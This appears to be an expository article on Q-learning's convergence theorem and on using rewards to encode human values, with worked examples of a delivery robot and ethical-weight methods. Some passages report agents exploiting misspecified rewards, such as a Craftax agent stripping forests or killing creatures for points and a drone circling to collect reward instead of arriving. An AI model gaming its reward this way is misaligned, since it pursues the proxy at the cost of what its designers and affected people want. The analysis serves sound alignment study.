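# Q-learning and value alignment: what the convergence guarantee says about rarely visited and dangerous states

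## Rewards, action-values and a small example

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989. For each action available in each situation, the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it will collect in the long run if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. It corrects the estimate each time it tries the action in that situation. In *Q-Learning* (1992), Watkins and Dayan proved that under certain conditions these estimates converge, with probability 1, to their true values. The condition they consider most important is that the agent must try every action in every situation an infinite number of times.

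Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose behaviour accords with what people value. If the rewards in Q-learning express human values, and if learning provably finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, then the trained agent should behave as people want. But the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Some situations come up very rarely, and in others a single try could do serious damage. Stating this difficulty exactly takes a little mathematics, most of which fits into an example with two situations and three numbers.

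### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state.

A state describes the present situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the position of a self-driving vehicle and the health of a patient as examples. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left or prescribing a drug. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, or the average of that number if it is random.

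The Markov assumption is that transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, so the state must include anything in the past that affects the future. Suppose a pedestrian who has just stepped off a robot's path is more likely than others to step back onto it. Then "path clear" is too coarse a state, and the designer needs to split it into at least two. Sutton and Barto also count the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when the hardware that performs it is inside the robot. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

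A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions, and therefore finitely many state-action pairs, each consisting of a state and an action available in it. Tabular Q-learning stores a separate number for each pair and does not generalise from one pair to another.

### Return, discount and policy

The agent's aim is to collect reward over the long run. The quantity it tries to make large is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

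r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and it must be strictly below 1 if the process runs forever, so that the sum stays finite. A reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. This quantity, H = 1/(1−γ), is also called the effective horizon because it roughly measures how many steps ahead matter. With γ = 0.9, the first ten rewards account for about 65% of the total weight, and the weight on a reward halves with every delay of a little under seven steps.

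The discount factor γ can determine which behaviour is best. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, the agent chooses between two loops, each of which returns to the start after two steps. The first gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is better when γ = 0, the second is better when γ = 0.9, and they are equally good when γ = 0.5.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or it may assign probabilities to several actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The action-value of a state s and action a under a policy is the expected return of an agent that takes a in s and follows the policy from then on.

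### Optimal action-values and the Bellman equation

The optimal action-value Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the best possible policy afterwards. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions available there.

The phrase "the best possible policy" only makes sense if a single policy can be best from every starting state. This is not obvious, since a policy might do very well from one starting state and badly from another. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun prove in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that some policy earns the maximum expected return from every starting state, and that this policy needs neither randomness nor a memory of the past. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* contrast this with the weaker aim of a high expected return averaged over a distribution of starting states. An agent can nearly meet the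 weaker standard while acting badly in a state it rarely reaches, but a policy that is optimal from every starting state has to act well there too.

The optimal action-values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q*(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Each state-action pair has its own equation.

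Q* appears on both sides of the equation, but only one table of numbers satisfies it. Suppose two tables did, and let d be the largest gap between them on any state-action pair. Both tables have the same immediate rewards, so they can differ only in the value of the next step. That difference is at most d, and the discount multiplies it by γ, so d is at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero.

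In each state, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward instead would often be a mistake. In an example from *MDP Basics*, one action earns 2 and another earns 1, but the first always leads to a state where there is nothing to earn, while the second leads there only 30% of the time. Q* already includes such consequences, so acting greedily with respect to Q* loses no expected return. Suppose the agent takes one greedy action and then acts optimally. Its expected return is the largest Q*(s,a), which equals V*(s). The same reasoning applies to each further greedy step, so the expected return is still V*(s) if the agent takes n greedy steps before acting optimally. Whatever it does after those n steps can change the return by at most γⁿ times a fixed amount, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows. An agent that always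 acts greedily therefore also has an expected return of V*(s) from any state s.

Q* is worth learning because, as Watkins and Dayan remark, an agent that has these values can easily decide what to do: it takes the action with the largest value in its current state. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, or even the exact values, since the greedy policy depends only on which action ranks highest. But the right action must rank highest in every state where the agent has a choice. If the wrong action ranks highest in one state, the greedy policy acts wrongly there, however accurate the rest of the table is.

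### The delivery robot

In this example, a robot carries parcels along a path. It has two states, W (path clear) and P (person in the path). In W it can only drive. In P it can either wait for the person to move or proceed regardless.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | drive | 1 | P with probability 0.001, otherwise W |
| P | wait | 0 | W |
| P | proceed | −100 | W |

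The discount is γ = 0.9. The best policy depends on the differences between rewards, not on their signs. Sutton and Barto ask their readers to prove this for tasks that never end. Here, adding 100 to every reward would raise every value by 1,000 and leave the best policy unchanged.

With three state-action pairs there are three Bellman equations. In P they read:

Q*(P,wait) = 0 + 0.9 V*(W)

Q*(P,proceed) = −100 + 0.9 V*(W)

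Waiting beats proceeding by exactly 100, whatever V*(W) turns out to be, because both actions lead to the same place. So V*(P) = 0.9 V*(W). In W there is only one action, so V*(W) is the same thing as Q*(W,drive):

V*(W) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.999 V*(W) + 0.001 × 0.9 V*(W)] = 1 + 0.89991 V*(W)

This gives V*(W) = 1/0.10009 = 9.991, so Q*(P,wait) = 0.9 × 9.991 = 8.992 and Q*(P,proceed) = −100 + 8.992 = −91.008. The greedy policy drives in W and waits in P.

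The example could be solved with algebra because the table lists every probability and reward. A Q-learning agent starts without that table and has to learn the same three numbers from experience, updating one estimate at a time towards what it has just observed. Even with a complete table, solving the equations directly is impractical for large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that the fastest computers of their day would need thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation.

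### A good score without knowledge of P

If nobody ever stepped into the path, V*(W) would be exactly 10. With P included, it is 9.991, less than 0.1% lower, provided the robot waits. The robot is in P for about one step in a thousand.

A robot can therefore score well on average with no information about P. One that always waits at P earns 0.999 per step in the long run. One that has learned nothing about P and tosses a coin there earns about 0.949, and one that always drives on earns 0.899, which is 90% of the best possible score, despite a collision at every encounter. Short tests distinguish the robots even less well, because about 37% of thousand-step runs that begin in W never reach P, and in those runs all three robots earn 1,000 points.

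Sutton and Barto point out that a learning method can put its effort into common states, because bad choices in states the agent is very unlikely to face have little effect on its total reward. Their example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, which plays exceptionally well although it may choose very badly in positions that never arise against experts, possibly a large fraction of all positions. This is reasonable in backgammon, where the worst a bad move can do is lose a game. The delivery robot's rare state, however, is the only one in which it can hurt anybody. Averaging over steps multiplies that harm by its frequency, so a loss of 100 once in a thousand steps becomes a loss of 0.1 per step, about the same as standing idle for one step in ten.

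How bad it is to know nothing about P depends on when the collision happens and whether it can be reversed. Behaviour during training is what the agent does while its estimates are still changing, including trial and error, and behaviour after training is what it does once people use the finished policy. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the same distinction when it separates mistakes that an operator can repair during development from catastrophes in deployment. Harm is reversible if some course of action leads back to the states where the agent can do well, and irreversible otherwise. In an example of irreversible harm from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach. By this definition, the delivery robot's collisions are reversible because "proceed" leads back to W and the robot drives on, regardless of what happened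 to the person. They would be irreversible if "proceed" led to a state with no way out.

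## Turning values into rewards: the argument that a trained Q-learner is aligned

The delivery robot waits for pedestrians because its designer set the reward for "proceed" at −100. If the designer had set it at +2, the same calculation would produce a robot that drives into people. Using Q-learning for value alignment means expressing human values as rewards like these and training the system on them. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, describe Q-learning as a common framework for doing this. In a systematic review, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that many systems designed to act ethically encode their ethics in the reward or objective, often as an extra reward alongside the task reward and sometimes as a penalty for bad conduct.

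### The six premises

The argument that such an agent ends up aligned needs six premises:

1. The reward ranks behaviour as the values do. In every state, the policies with the highest expected return are ones that the values approve of.
2. Training keeps updating every state-action pair, without end.
3. Training lasts long enough that the remaining errors are too small to change which action ranks highest in any state.
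4. The visits that training requires do no unacceptable harm.
5. After training, the agent acts greedily, in the same environment it trained in.
6. The agent stores its action-values in a table.

It follows that the agent behaves as the values require in every state.

If training keeps updating every state-action pair indefinitely, lasts long enough and uses a table, then by the convergence theorem the Q-values get close enough to Q* for the right action to rank highest in every state. The greedy policy then earns the highest expected return from every state, and by premise 1 that is the behaviour the values call for. This derivation doesn't use premise 4, so a robot could injure a thousand people during training and still finish with a perfect table. Premise 4 is on the list because people also care about what happens during training. It can conflict with premise 2, since updating "proceed"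 in P indefinitely requires the robot to keep driving at people.

The sections below test premises 2 to 6. Premise 1 comes first because the other five imply only that the agent is good at maximizing its reward, whatever that reward is.

### Separate rewards for the task and for ethics

Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar have developed the most explicit version of the argument. In much of the earlier work, designers rewarded good conduct and expected the agent to learn it, but had no guarantee that it would. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto's (2023) doctoral thesis, makes the designer of the environment responsible for setting the rewards so that ethical behaviour provably earns the agent the most reward.

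Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, define a moral value as a finite set of norms, which prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and a function that scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it). They include both because some actions, such as acts of charity, are good without being obligatory. They turn this definition into an ethical reward that subtracts 1 for each norm violation and adds the score of each praiseworthy action. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted receive 0. The agent also receives an individual reward for doing its job, regardless of ethics.

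A policy counts as ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much praise as any policy could. The designer wants the agent to learn an ethical policy that also earns as much individual reward as an ethical policy can. But Q-learning works with a single reward, so the designer has to combine the two:

individual reward + w × ethical reward

The number w is the ethical weight. Suppose the delivery robot's "proceed" action earns the usual 1 point for driving and violates a norm. The combined reward for proceeding is then 1 − w, the reward for waiting is 0, and both actions lead back to W. Any weight above 1 therefore makes waiting optimal. The −100 in the robot's table corresponds to a weight of 101, far more than necessary.

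A sufficient weight exists in every finite environment that has at least one ethical policy. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, proves this as follows. If an unethical policy currently earns more reward than the ethical ones, its ethical return is still lower than theirs in some state. Raising the weight w shrinks its lead in that state, and at some finite weight the lead is gone. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these weights is the largest. Above it, no unethical policy is optimal. The ethical policies all have the same ethical return, so the individual reward determines which of them is optimal.

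The proof depends on the assumption that an ethical policy exists. The assumption fails if, for instance, the most praiseworthy course of action involves breaking a norm. The combined ethical reward then lets praise offset violations, so an agent could break one norm in order to perform two fully praiseworthy acts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set genuine moral dilemmas aside, following Stuart Russell's argument that when there are good reasons for every option, a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a human would. This argument may be reasonable for evenly balanced dilemmas, but norms can also conflict when most people would agree on what to do.

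To find the weight, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of positive weights. It then takes the two policies in this set with the highest ethical returns and solves for the weight at which they tie. Any larger weight makes the most ethical policy optimal, because policies with still lower ethical returns are already suboptimal at the tie. The designer uses a weight just above the tie to change the original task as little as possible.

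### The public civility game

In the worked example, two agents walk to their destinations on a small grid. Only the left agent learns, and garbage blocks its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin. The other agent follows a fixed route, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step. The learning agent's individual reward is 20 at its destination and −1 anywhere else. Its ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin. The discount γ is 0.7.

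The convex hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Optimal for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

These are discounted returns from the starting state, and readers can check some of them by hand. Three steps at −1 followed by a reward of 20 give −2.19 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67. Five steps at −1 before the 20 give 0.59, so acting civilly takes the agent two extra steps. The ethical and regimented policies tie when 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 7. The article suggests w = 7.1.

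Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors then trained an agent with Q-learning, using a step size of 0.8 and an ε-greedy behaviour policy (one that usually takes the greedy action and otherwise picks an action at random). The agent's returns settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The journal article reports this run with a weight of 0.71, which looks like a leftover from the workshop version. The ethical rewards in that version are 10 and −10, so a weight ten times smaller has the same effect, and the weighted reward for using the bin is 7.1 in both versions. With the journal article's rewards, a weight of 0.71 would give the unethical policy a much higher score, about 4.3 against 0.8. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows how easily a change of scale can reverse which policy earns the higher combined reward.

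A weight just above the threshold also leaves very little room for estimation error. At 7.1, the ethical policy earns 2.294 from the start and the regimented one 2.282, so the agent has to estimate its action-values precisely enough to detect a difference of about 0.012. Raising the weight to 14 would widen the gap to 0.84. The smallest sufficient weight is therefore the hardest to learn with, and a designer who cares about premise 3 has a reason to choose a larger one.

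### What the theorem proves and what training has to add

Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors prove that ethical behaviour is optimal in the environment they design. This result would hold even if the agent learned nothing. To claim that the agent learns this behaviour, they rely on the convergence of Q-learning. The condition in the 2022 article is that the agent needs a learning algorithm capable of finding the optimal policy. Their theorem establishes Premise 1, but the remaining premises need separate support.

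The training run gives only limited support for those premises. In this game, the garbage blocks the agent's path at the start of every episode, so the agent faces its one moral decision thousands of times, whereas the delivery robot faces its moral decision about once in a thousand steps. Success on the grid shows that Q-learning can find the ethical policy when the morally important state is also the one the agent visits most.

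The usual method of computing the convex hull requires the transition probabilities, and a designer who has computed the hull already has the ethical policy. She could install that policy in the agent directly, without training. Q-learning is useful when nobody has the full table of probabilities, but then nobody can compute the exact weight. Any weight above the threshold works, which partly solves this problem, because a rough model and a large weight may be enough.

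The calculation can also miss states. The formal condition requires the ethical policy to be better than the alternatives in every state, but the workshop paper reduces this to one comparison for each possible starting state. If a policy is the only optimal one from the start, it is also optimal in every state it has some chance of reaching, however small. The comparison doesn't cover states the policy never enters. An agent might enter one of these through a random exploratory action, and the reward for acting unethically there might be too large for the chosen weight to outweigh.

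### More than one value

Most people hold several values, and these can conflict. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case by combining it with linear programming. Its example is an autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's individual objective). The behaviour the vehicle learns depends on how the designer orders the three.

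The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* use no weights. They maximise the first reward, then maximise the second as far as possible without reducing the first, and so on down the list. They have their own proof of convergence. Nobody has to find a sufficient weight, but somebody still has to decide which value goes first. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out more generally that multi-objective methods find the efficient trade-offs without settling which one to deploy, and that it is unclear how to use these methods when ethical rewards are fundamentally incomparable.

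### Faithful to the reward, right or wrong

If premises 2 to 6 all hold, the agent does whatever earns the most reward, even where the designer specified the reward wrongly. Better exploration and longer training can make the outcome worse, because they lead the agent to exploitable errors in the reward that it would otherwise have missed. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) give the example of Craftax, a survival game in which an agent rewarded only for progress will strip a forest bare or kill a harmless creature for a few more points.

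A defender of the argument can reply that a bad objective is not the fault of the learning method, and that the reward doesn't have to be exact as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Rigley and colleagues cite a survey of published reward functions for autonomous vehicles in which the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1,000. If the choice is between hitting a pedestrian and waiting one step, every penalty in that range leads to the same choice. The size of the penalty matters when the vehicle has to weigh a risk of collision against a delay.

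Rigley and colleagues propose taking such numbers from models that specialists already use. They simulated a drone on five 20×20 grids for each of three settings: dropping aid after a disaster, crossing a game reserve, and carrying a defibrillator to a patient in cardiac arrest. On each grid, they used Q-learning to train five agents with hand-set rewards and one whose reward came from a model, such as a formula that relates survival to the minutes before defibrillation.

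In the game reserve, the modelled reward produced routes that disturbed no wildlife on any of the five grids, while the hand-set rewards often produced routes that did, despite explicit penalties. In the disaster setting, the modelled reward relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward on four of five grids, though the best hand-set reward sometimes did better. In the medical setting, the modelled reward only equalled the best hand-set reward, and a simple penalty for each step was enough.

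The comparison somewhat favours the models because Rigley and colleagues scored the agents on much the same quantities that the modelled rewards contain. A single programmer also wrote all the hand-set rewards. But their results show how much depends on one person's choice of numbers.

Models don't remove the need for judgement either. Rigley and colleagues had to choose a reward of 50 for arriving, and they shifted the modelled disaster and medical rewards below zero to stop the drone from circling over valuable squares. Unlike the delivery robot's task, a flight ends at its destination, so if the rewards along the way were positive, the drone could collect more by not arriving.

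Designers find errors like this by watching what the agent does and adjusting the reward. Rigley and colleagues cite experiments in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a good reward function for a 4×4 grid. This method only corrects mistakes that show up during testing. Suppose the delivery robot's designer never thought about pedestrians, and "proceed" in P simply earns the usual 1 point for driving. Under the greedy policy, the robot will drive on, and many of her short tests will contain no pedestrian. To set rewards by hand, a designer has to list every morally important situation, and the rare ones are the easiest to leave off. Visiting P more often during training wouldn't help, because the agent would only learn the wrong values more accurately.

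### Values that fit no reward

Even a careful designer may find that no reward function expresses what she wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some sets of acceptable behaviour, no reward that depends only on the current state and action makes exactly that behaviour optimal.

For example, a robot might pass people in two corridors. It may keep left in both or right in both, but switching sides confuses people. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, left and right must tie for the highest action-value in each corridor. Any policy that takes a highest-valued action in every state is optimal, so keeping left in the first corridor and right in the second is optimal too. No reward can rule out that policy without also ruling out one of the acceptable ones.

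This matters less for alignment than it first appears, because the designer only needs every optimal policy to be acceptable. Some acceptable policies can be suboptimal. A small bonus for keeping left makes "left in both" the only optimal policy, which leaves nobody worse off.

Values that call for randomness are harder to express as rewards. Suppose a robot has one dose of medicine and two patients with equal need, and fairness requires a coin toss. A random choice between two actions earns the maximum expected reward only if each action earns that maximum by itself. So if tossing the coin is optimal, always giving the dose to the first patient is optimal too, whatever rewards are assigned to these states and actions.

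The usual remedy is to add information to the state. If the state records which side the robot took in the first corridor, the reward can penalise switching. If it records the result of a coin toss, the reward can depend on heads or tails. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent's record of following social norms. Its state includes a "reputation" between 0 and 1, which falls when the agent violates a norm and then gradually recovers. A low reputation shrinks the agent's positive rewards and enlarges its negative ones.

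In their demonstration, an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 100, under a social norm against walking on the lawn. If reputation recovers within four steps, the path that cuts across most of the lawn has a return of 86, against 67 for the path that avoids it. If recovery takes eight steps, a path that crosses less of the lawn still has a return of 73. Keeping off the lawn becomes optimal only when recovery takes nine steps or more. The designer no longer needs an ethical weight, but she has to choose how quickly reputation recovers. For mandatory norms, Varys and colleagues' system replaces any action that would violate one, rather than relying on the reward.

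### Rare harm at a price

Q-learning maximises expected return, so enough reward can outweigh any harm that has a finite penalty. Suppose the delivery robot can also speed in W, which earns 1.1 per step instead of 1 but adds a probability p of a collision with a penalty of 100. If speeding changes nothing else, it is the better choice whenever 100p < 0.1, or p is below one in a thousand. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers this threshold to one in a hundred thousand. For any finite penalty, speeding is still the better choice if the probability of a collision is low enough.

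The theorem about ethical weights provides a partial answer. If speeding carries a fixed, known risk, a large enough penalty makes it suboptimal, but the penalty has to grow in proportion to 1/p, and the designer needs to know how small p can be. If ordinary driving also carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes it optimal for the robot to park and never deliver anything. Few people would want that, because people generally accept some risk from traffic in return for its benefits. A finite penalty for harm may therefore be closer to their values than a ban.

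Other values set a limit, and an average can hide how often the agent exceeds it. Over ten episodes, one violation in each gives the same average as ten in a single episode. Singh and colleagues argue that no weighted sum of rewards over states and actions can express a limit on violations per episode. They compared ways of training agents in Craftax, where violations included killing passive animals for food when farming was possible. One method used fixed weights, another adjusted the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations within a limit, and a third gave almost no credit for an episode's score once that episode exceeded its limit.

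The methods were indistinguishable when compared on average score and average violations. They differed in the worst tenth of episodes, among agents with similar average scores and a budget of one violation. In those episodes, agents trained on a per-episode budget averaged 1.04 violations, those trained on an average budget 1.14, and those trained with fixed weights 2.20. Each configuration had only three training runs, and the agents were neural networks trained with a different algorithm from Q-learning. But the problem with averages comes from the objective, so switching to Q-learning wouldn't remove it.

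To train on a per-episode budget, Singh and colleagues added the episode's running totals to what the agent observes. At each step, they rewarded it with the change in the episode's overall score, including the effect of any violations. Without discounting, these rewards add up exactly to the final score, so the per-episode budget becomes an ordinary reward over a larger set of states. A tabular Q-learner could use the same method, but every combination of situation and running total would be a separate state. High violation counts occur only in bad episodes, so the agent would have the least experience of the states where the limit matters most.

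## The Q-learning update and why it converges

Suppose the designer has found a reward that ranks behaviour as her values do. The optimal action-values Q* then describe the behaviour she wants. The agent begins training with a table of arbitrary numbers and no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Watkins's update rule uses each step of experience to correct one entry of the table, and the convergence theorem gives conditions under which these corrections make every entry converge to its optimal value.

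### The update rule

In state s, the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then replaces its estimate for the pair it has just tried:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The quantity in square brackets is the target, the agent's new evidence about the pair's value. It is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current table. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target that the update closes. With α = 1 the target replaces the old estimate, and with α = 0 nothing changes.

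The target has the same form as the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. But the agent can't average over all possible next states without knowing their probabilities, so it uses the one next state it has observed. It doesn't know Q* either, so it uses its current estimates. Those estimates are still wrong early in learning, so early targets are wrong even when the observed next state is typical.

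The target uses the best action in s′, even if the agent takes a random exploratory action there. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning it learns the values of one policy (here the optimal one) while another, the behaviour policy, chooses the actions.

### Six steps of the delivery robot

The delivery robot starts with zeros in all three entries and a step size of 0.5. The first drive earns 1 and leads back to W, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and Q(W,drive) moves halfway to it, from 0 to 0.5. On the second drive the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.975. Suppose a person steps into the path at the end of the fourth drive, much earlier than usual, and the robot waits.

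| Step | Pair tried | Next state | Target | Q(W,drive) | Q(P,wait) | Q(P,proceed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, drive | W | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | W, drive | W | 1.45 | 0.975 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | W, drive | W | 1.878 | 1.426 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | W, drive | P | 1 | 1.213 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | P, wait | W | 1.092 | 1.213 | 0.546 | 0 |
| 6 | W, drive | W | 2.092 | 1.652 | 0.546 | 0 |

Q(W,drive) falls at step 4, although the robot received its usual reward, because the table still gives P a value of 0 and the update therefore includes no future reward. The true value of P is 8.992, and later visits will correct the mistake. In a typical run, the first person appears after about a thousand drives, when Q(W,drive) has reached 10, and the same mistake then cuts it to 5.5 in one step.

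If the robot had proceeded at step 5, the target would have been −100 + 0.9 × 1.213 = −98.908, and Q(P,proceed) would have dropped to −49.454. Because the robot waited, that entry is still at its starting value of 0. Each update changes only the entry for the state-action pair the robot has just tried, so the thousand or so drives between encounters leave both entries for P unchanged.

Even the entry that the robot updates all the time converges more slowly than a step size of 0.5 suggests. If nobody ever stepped into the path, Q(W,drive) would equal 10(1 − 0.95ⁿ) after n drives. Each drive closes half the gap between the estimate and its target, but the target depends on the estimate and starts out nearly as low, so each drive closes only 5% of the gap to the true value.

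### The theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved convergence under these conditions:

- The environment is a finite MDP, and the agent stores a separate number for each state-action pair.
- The rewards are bounded, and the discount γ is below 1.
- The agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, let α₁, α₂, α₃, … be the step sizes at its first, second, third and later updates. Their sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … is infinite, while the sum of their squares α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … is finite.

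Then, with probability 1, every Q(s,a) converges to Q*(s,a). "With probability 1" means that learning can fail in some conceivable histories, such as one where every drive from some point on happens to end in W, but the total probability of those histories is zero.

The condition that each state-action pair's step sizes sum to infinity already requires infinitely many updates to that pair. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gives every pair a step size at every time step and sets it to zero unless the agent is updating that pair. No step size exceeds 1, so the step sizes for a pair updated only 50 times sum to at most 50. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, also note that the sum can be infinite only if the agent visits the pair infinitely often.

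An agent can try a state-action pair infinitely often without the step sizes for that pair adding up to infinity. Suppose the agent uses the step size 1/t at time t, whichever pair it is trying, and tries one particular pair only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The step sizes for that pair, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, add up to only 1, so about 29% of the weight stays on the pair's initial value forever. The agent must therefore visit each pair often enough for its shrinking step sizes to add up to infinity.

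Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many trials may seem a strong condition, but argue that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one. Outcomes are random, and any finite number of trials can be unrepresentative. They also point out that the steps need not form one continuous sequence. A designer with a simulator can therefore put the robot in P as often as she likes, without waiting for someone to walk into the path.

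As the table converges, the greedy policy also becomes optimal. In P, waiting is worth 100 more than proceeding, so the greedy policy waits once both estimates are off by less than 50. In any finite MDP, every error eventually stays below half the smallest gap between a best action and the next best, and from then on the greedy policy is optimal in every state. But the theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and the designer can't tell from the table whether it has.

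### The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error

The easiest proof to follow begins with an imaginary agent that knows all the transition probabilities. It can update every state-action pair at once by putting the entries of its table Q into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. This replaces Q with a new table TQ, where T is the Bellman operator. Q* is the only table that T leaves unchanged.

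The earlier argument that only one table satisfies the equation applies here too. If no entry of Q differs from the corresponding entry of Q* by more than D, the values of the best next actions also differ by at most D, because changing several numbers by at most D each can't change the largest by more than D. After discounting, every entry of TQ is within γD of the corresponding entry of Q*.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the same calculation for a fixed policy. The average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum, and the error again shrinks by a factor of γ.

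For the delivery robot, a table of zeros has a largest error of 91.008, in the entry for proceeding. Applying T once fills in the immediate rewards of 1, 0 and −100, which reduces the largest error to 8.992. Applying it again gives 1.899, 0.9 and −99.1, with a largest error of 8.092. Each further application reduces the remaining error by a tenth.

This procedure is called value iteration. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) describes Q-learning as a stochastic form of it. Unlike value iteration, Q-learning uses one random next state instead of the average over possible next states, and it updates one pair at a time. The proof has to account for both differences.

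### Each update adds noise with mean zero

The next state s′ occurs with probability P(s′|s,a). If the agent could try the same state-action pair (s,a) many times without updating the Q-table, the average target would approach (TQ)(s,a). Each target is that value plus a random error with mean zero.

For example, suppose that Q(W,drive) is 10 and both entries for P are 0. After a drive, the target is 10 with probability 0.999 and 1 with probability 0.001. The mean is 9.991, so the noise is +0.009 on almost every drive and −8.991 on about one in a thousand.

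One reason to store action-values, and not just a value for each state, is that the agent can learn them from single transitions. As Jaakkola and colleagues observe, the maximum over next actions is inside the average in the equation for Q*, so one observed transition gives an unbiased sample. In the equation for state values, the maximum is taken after the averaging, so the agent would have to know the average for each action before it could pick the largest.

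The noise has mean zero only if the agent decides which pair to update before it sees the outcome, and Tsitsiklis includes this among his assumptions. A designer would violate it if she deleted every record of a drive that ended in P, perhaps because she thought the data were faulty. Q(W,drive) would then converge to 10 instead of 9.991.

### Averaging removes the noise

The next part of the proof follows the noise on its own. At each update of a pair, the noise accumulated in its estimate changes as follows:

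accumulated noise ← (1 − α) × accumulated noise + α × new noise

If the step size at the nth update is 1/n, the accumulated noise is the average of all the noise so far, which tends to zero. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed in 1951 that other step sizes also work, and the two conditions on sums in the Q-learning theorem come from their work.

Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the influence of the initial value on the estimate shrinks to zero. After n updates, the weight remaining on the initial value is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ). Each factor 1 − αₖ is at most e^(−αₖ), so the product is at most e^(−(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)), which tends to zero as n grows. The weight on the noise from any given update tends to zero for the same reason.

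If each noise term has variance at most σ², a term that enters with weight α adds at most α²σ² to the variance of the estimate. Because the squared weights have a finite sum, all the terms after a sufficiently late update add almost nothing in total. Later updates shrink the contribution of the earlier terms toward zero, so the variance tends to zero.

This calculation shows that the accumulated noise becomes small on average. Proving that it tends to zero with probability 1 is harder, and Regehr and Ayoub take that stronger result from a 1978 book by Harold Kushner and Dean Clark.

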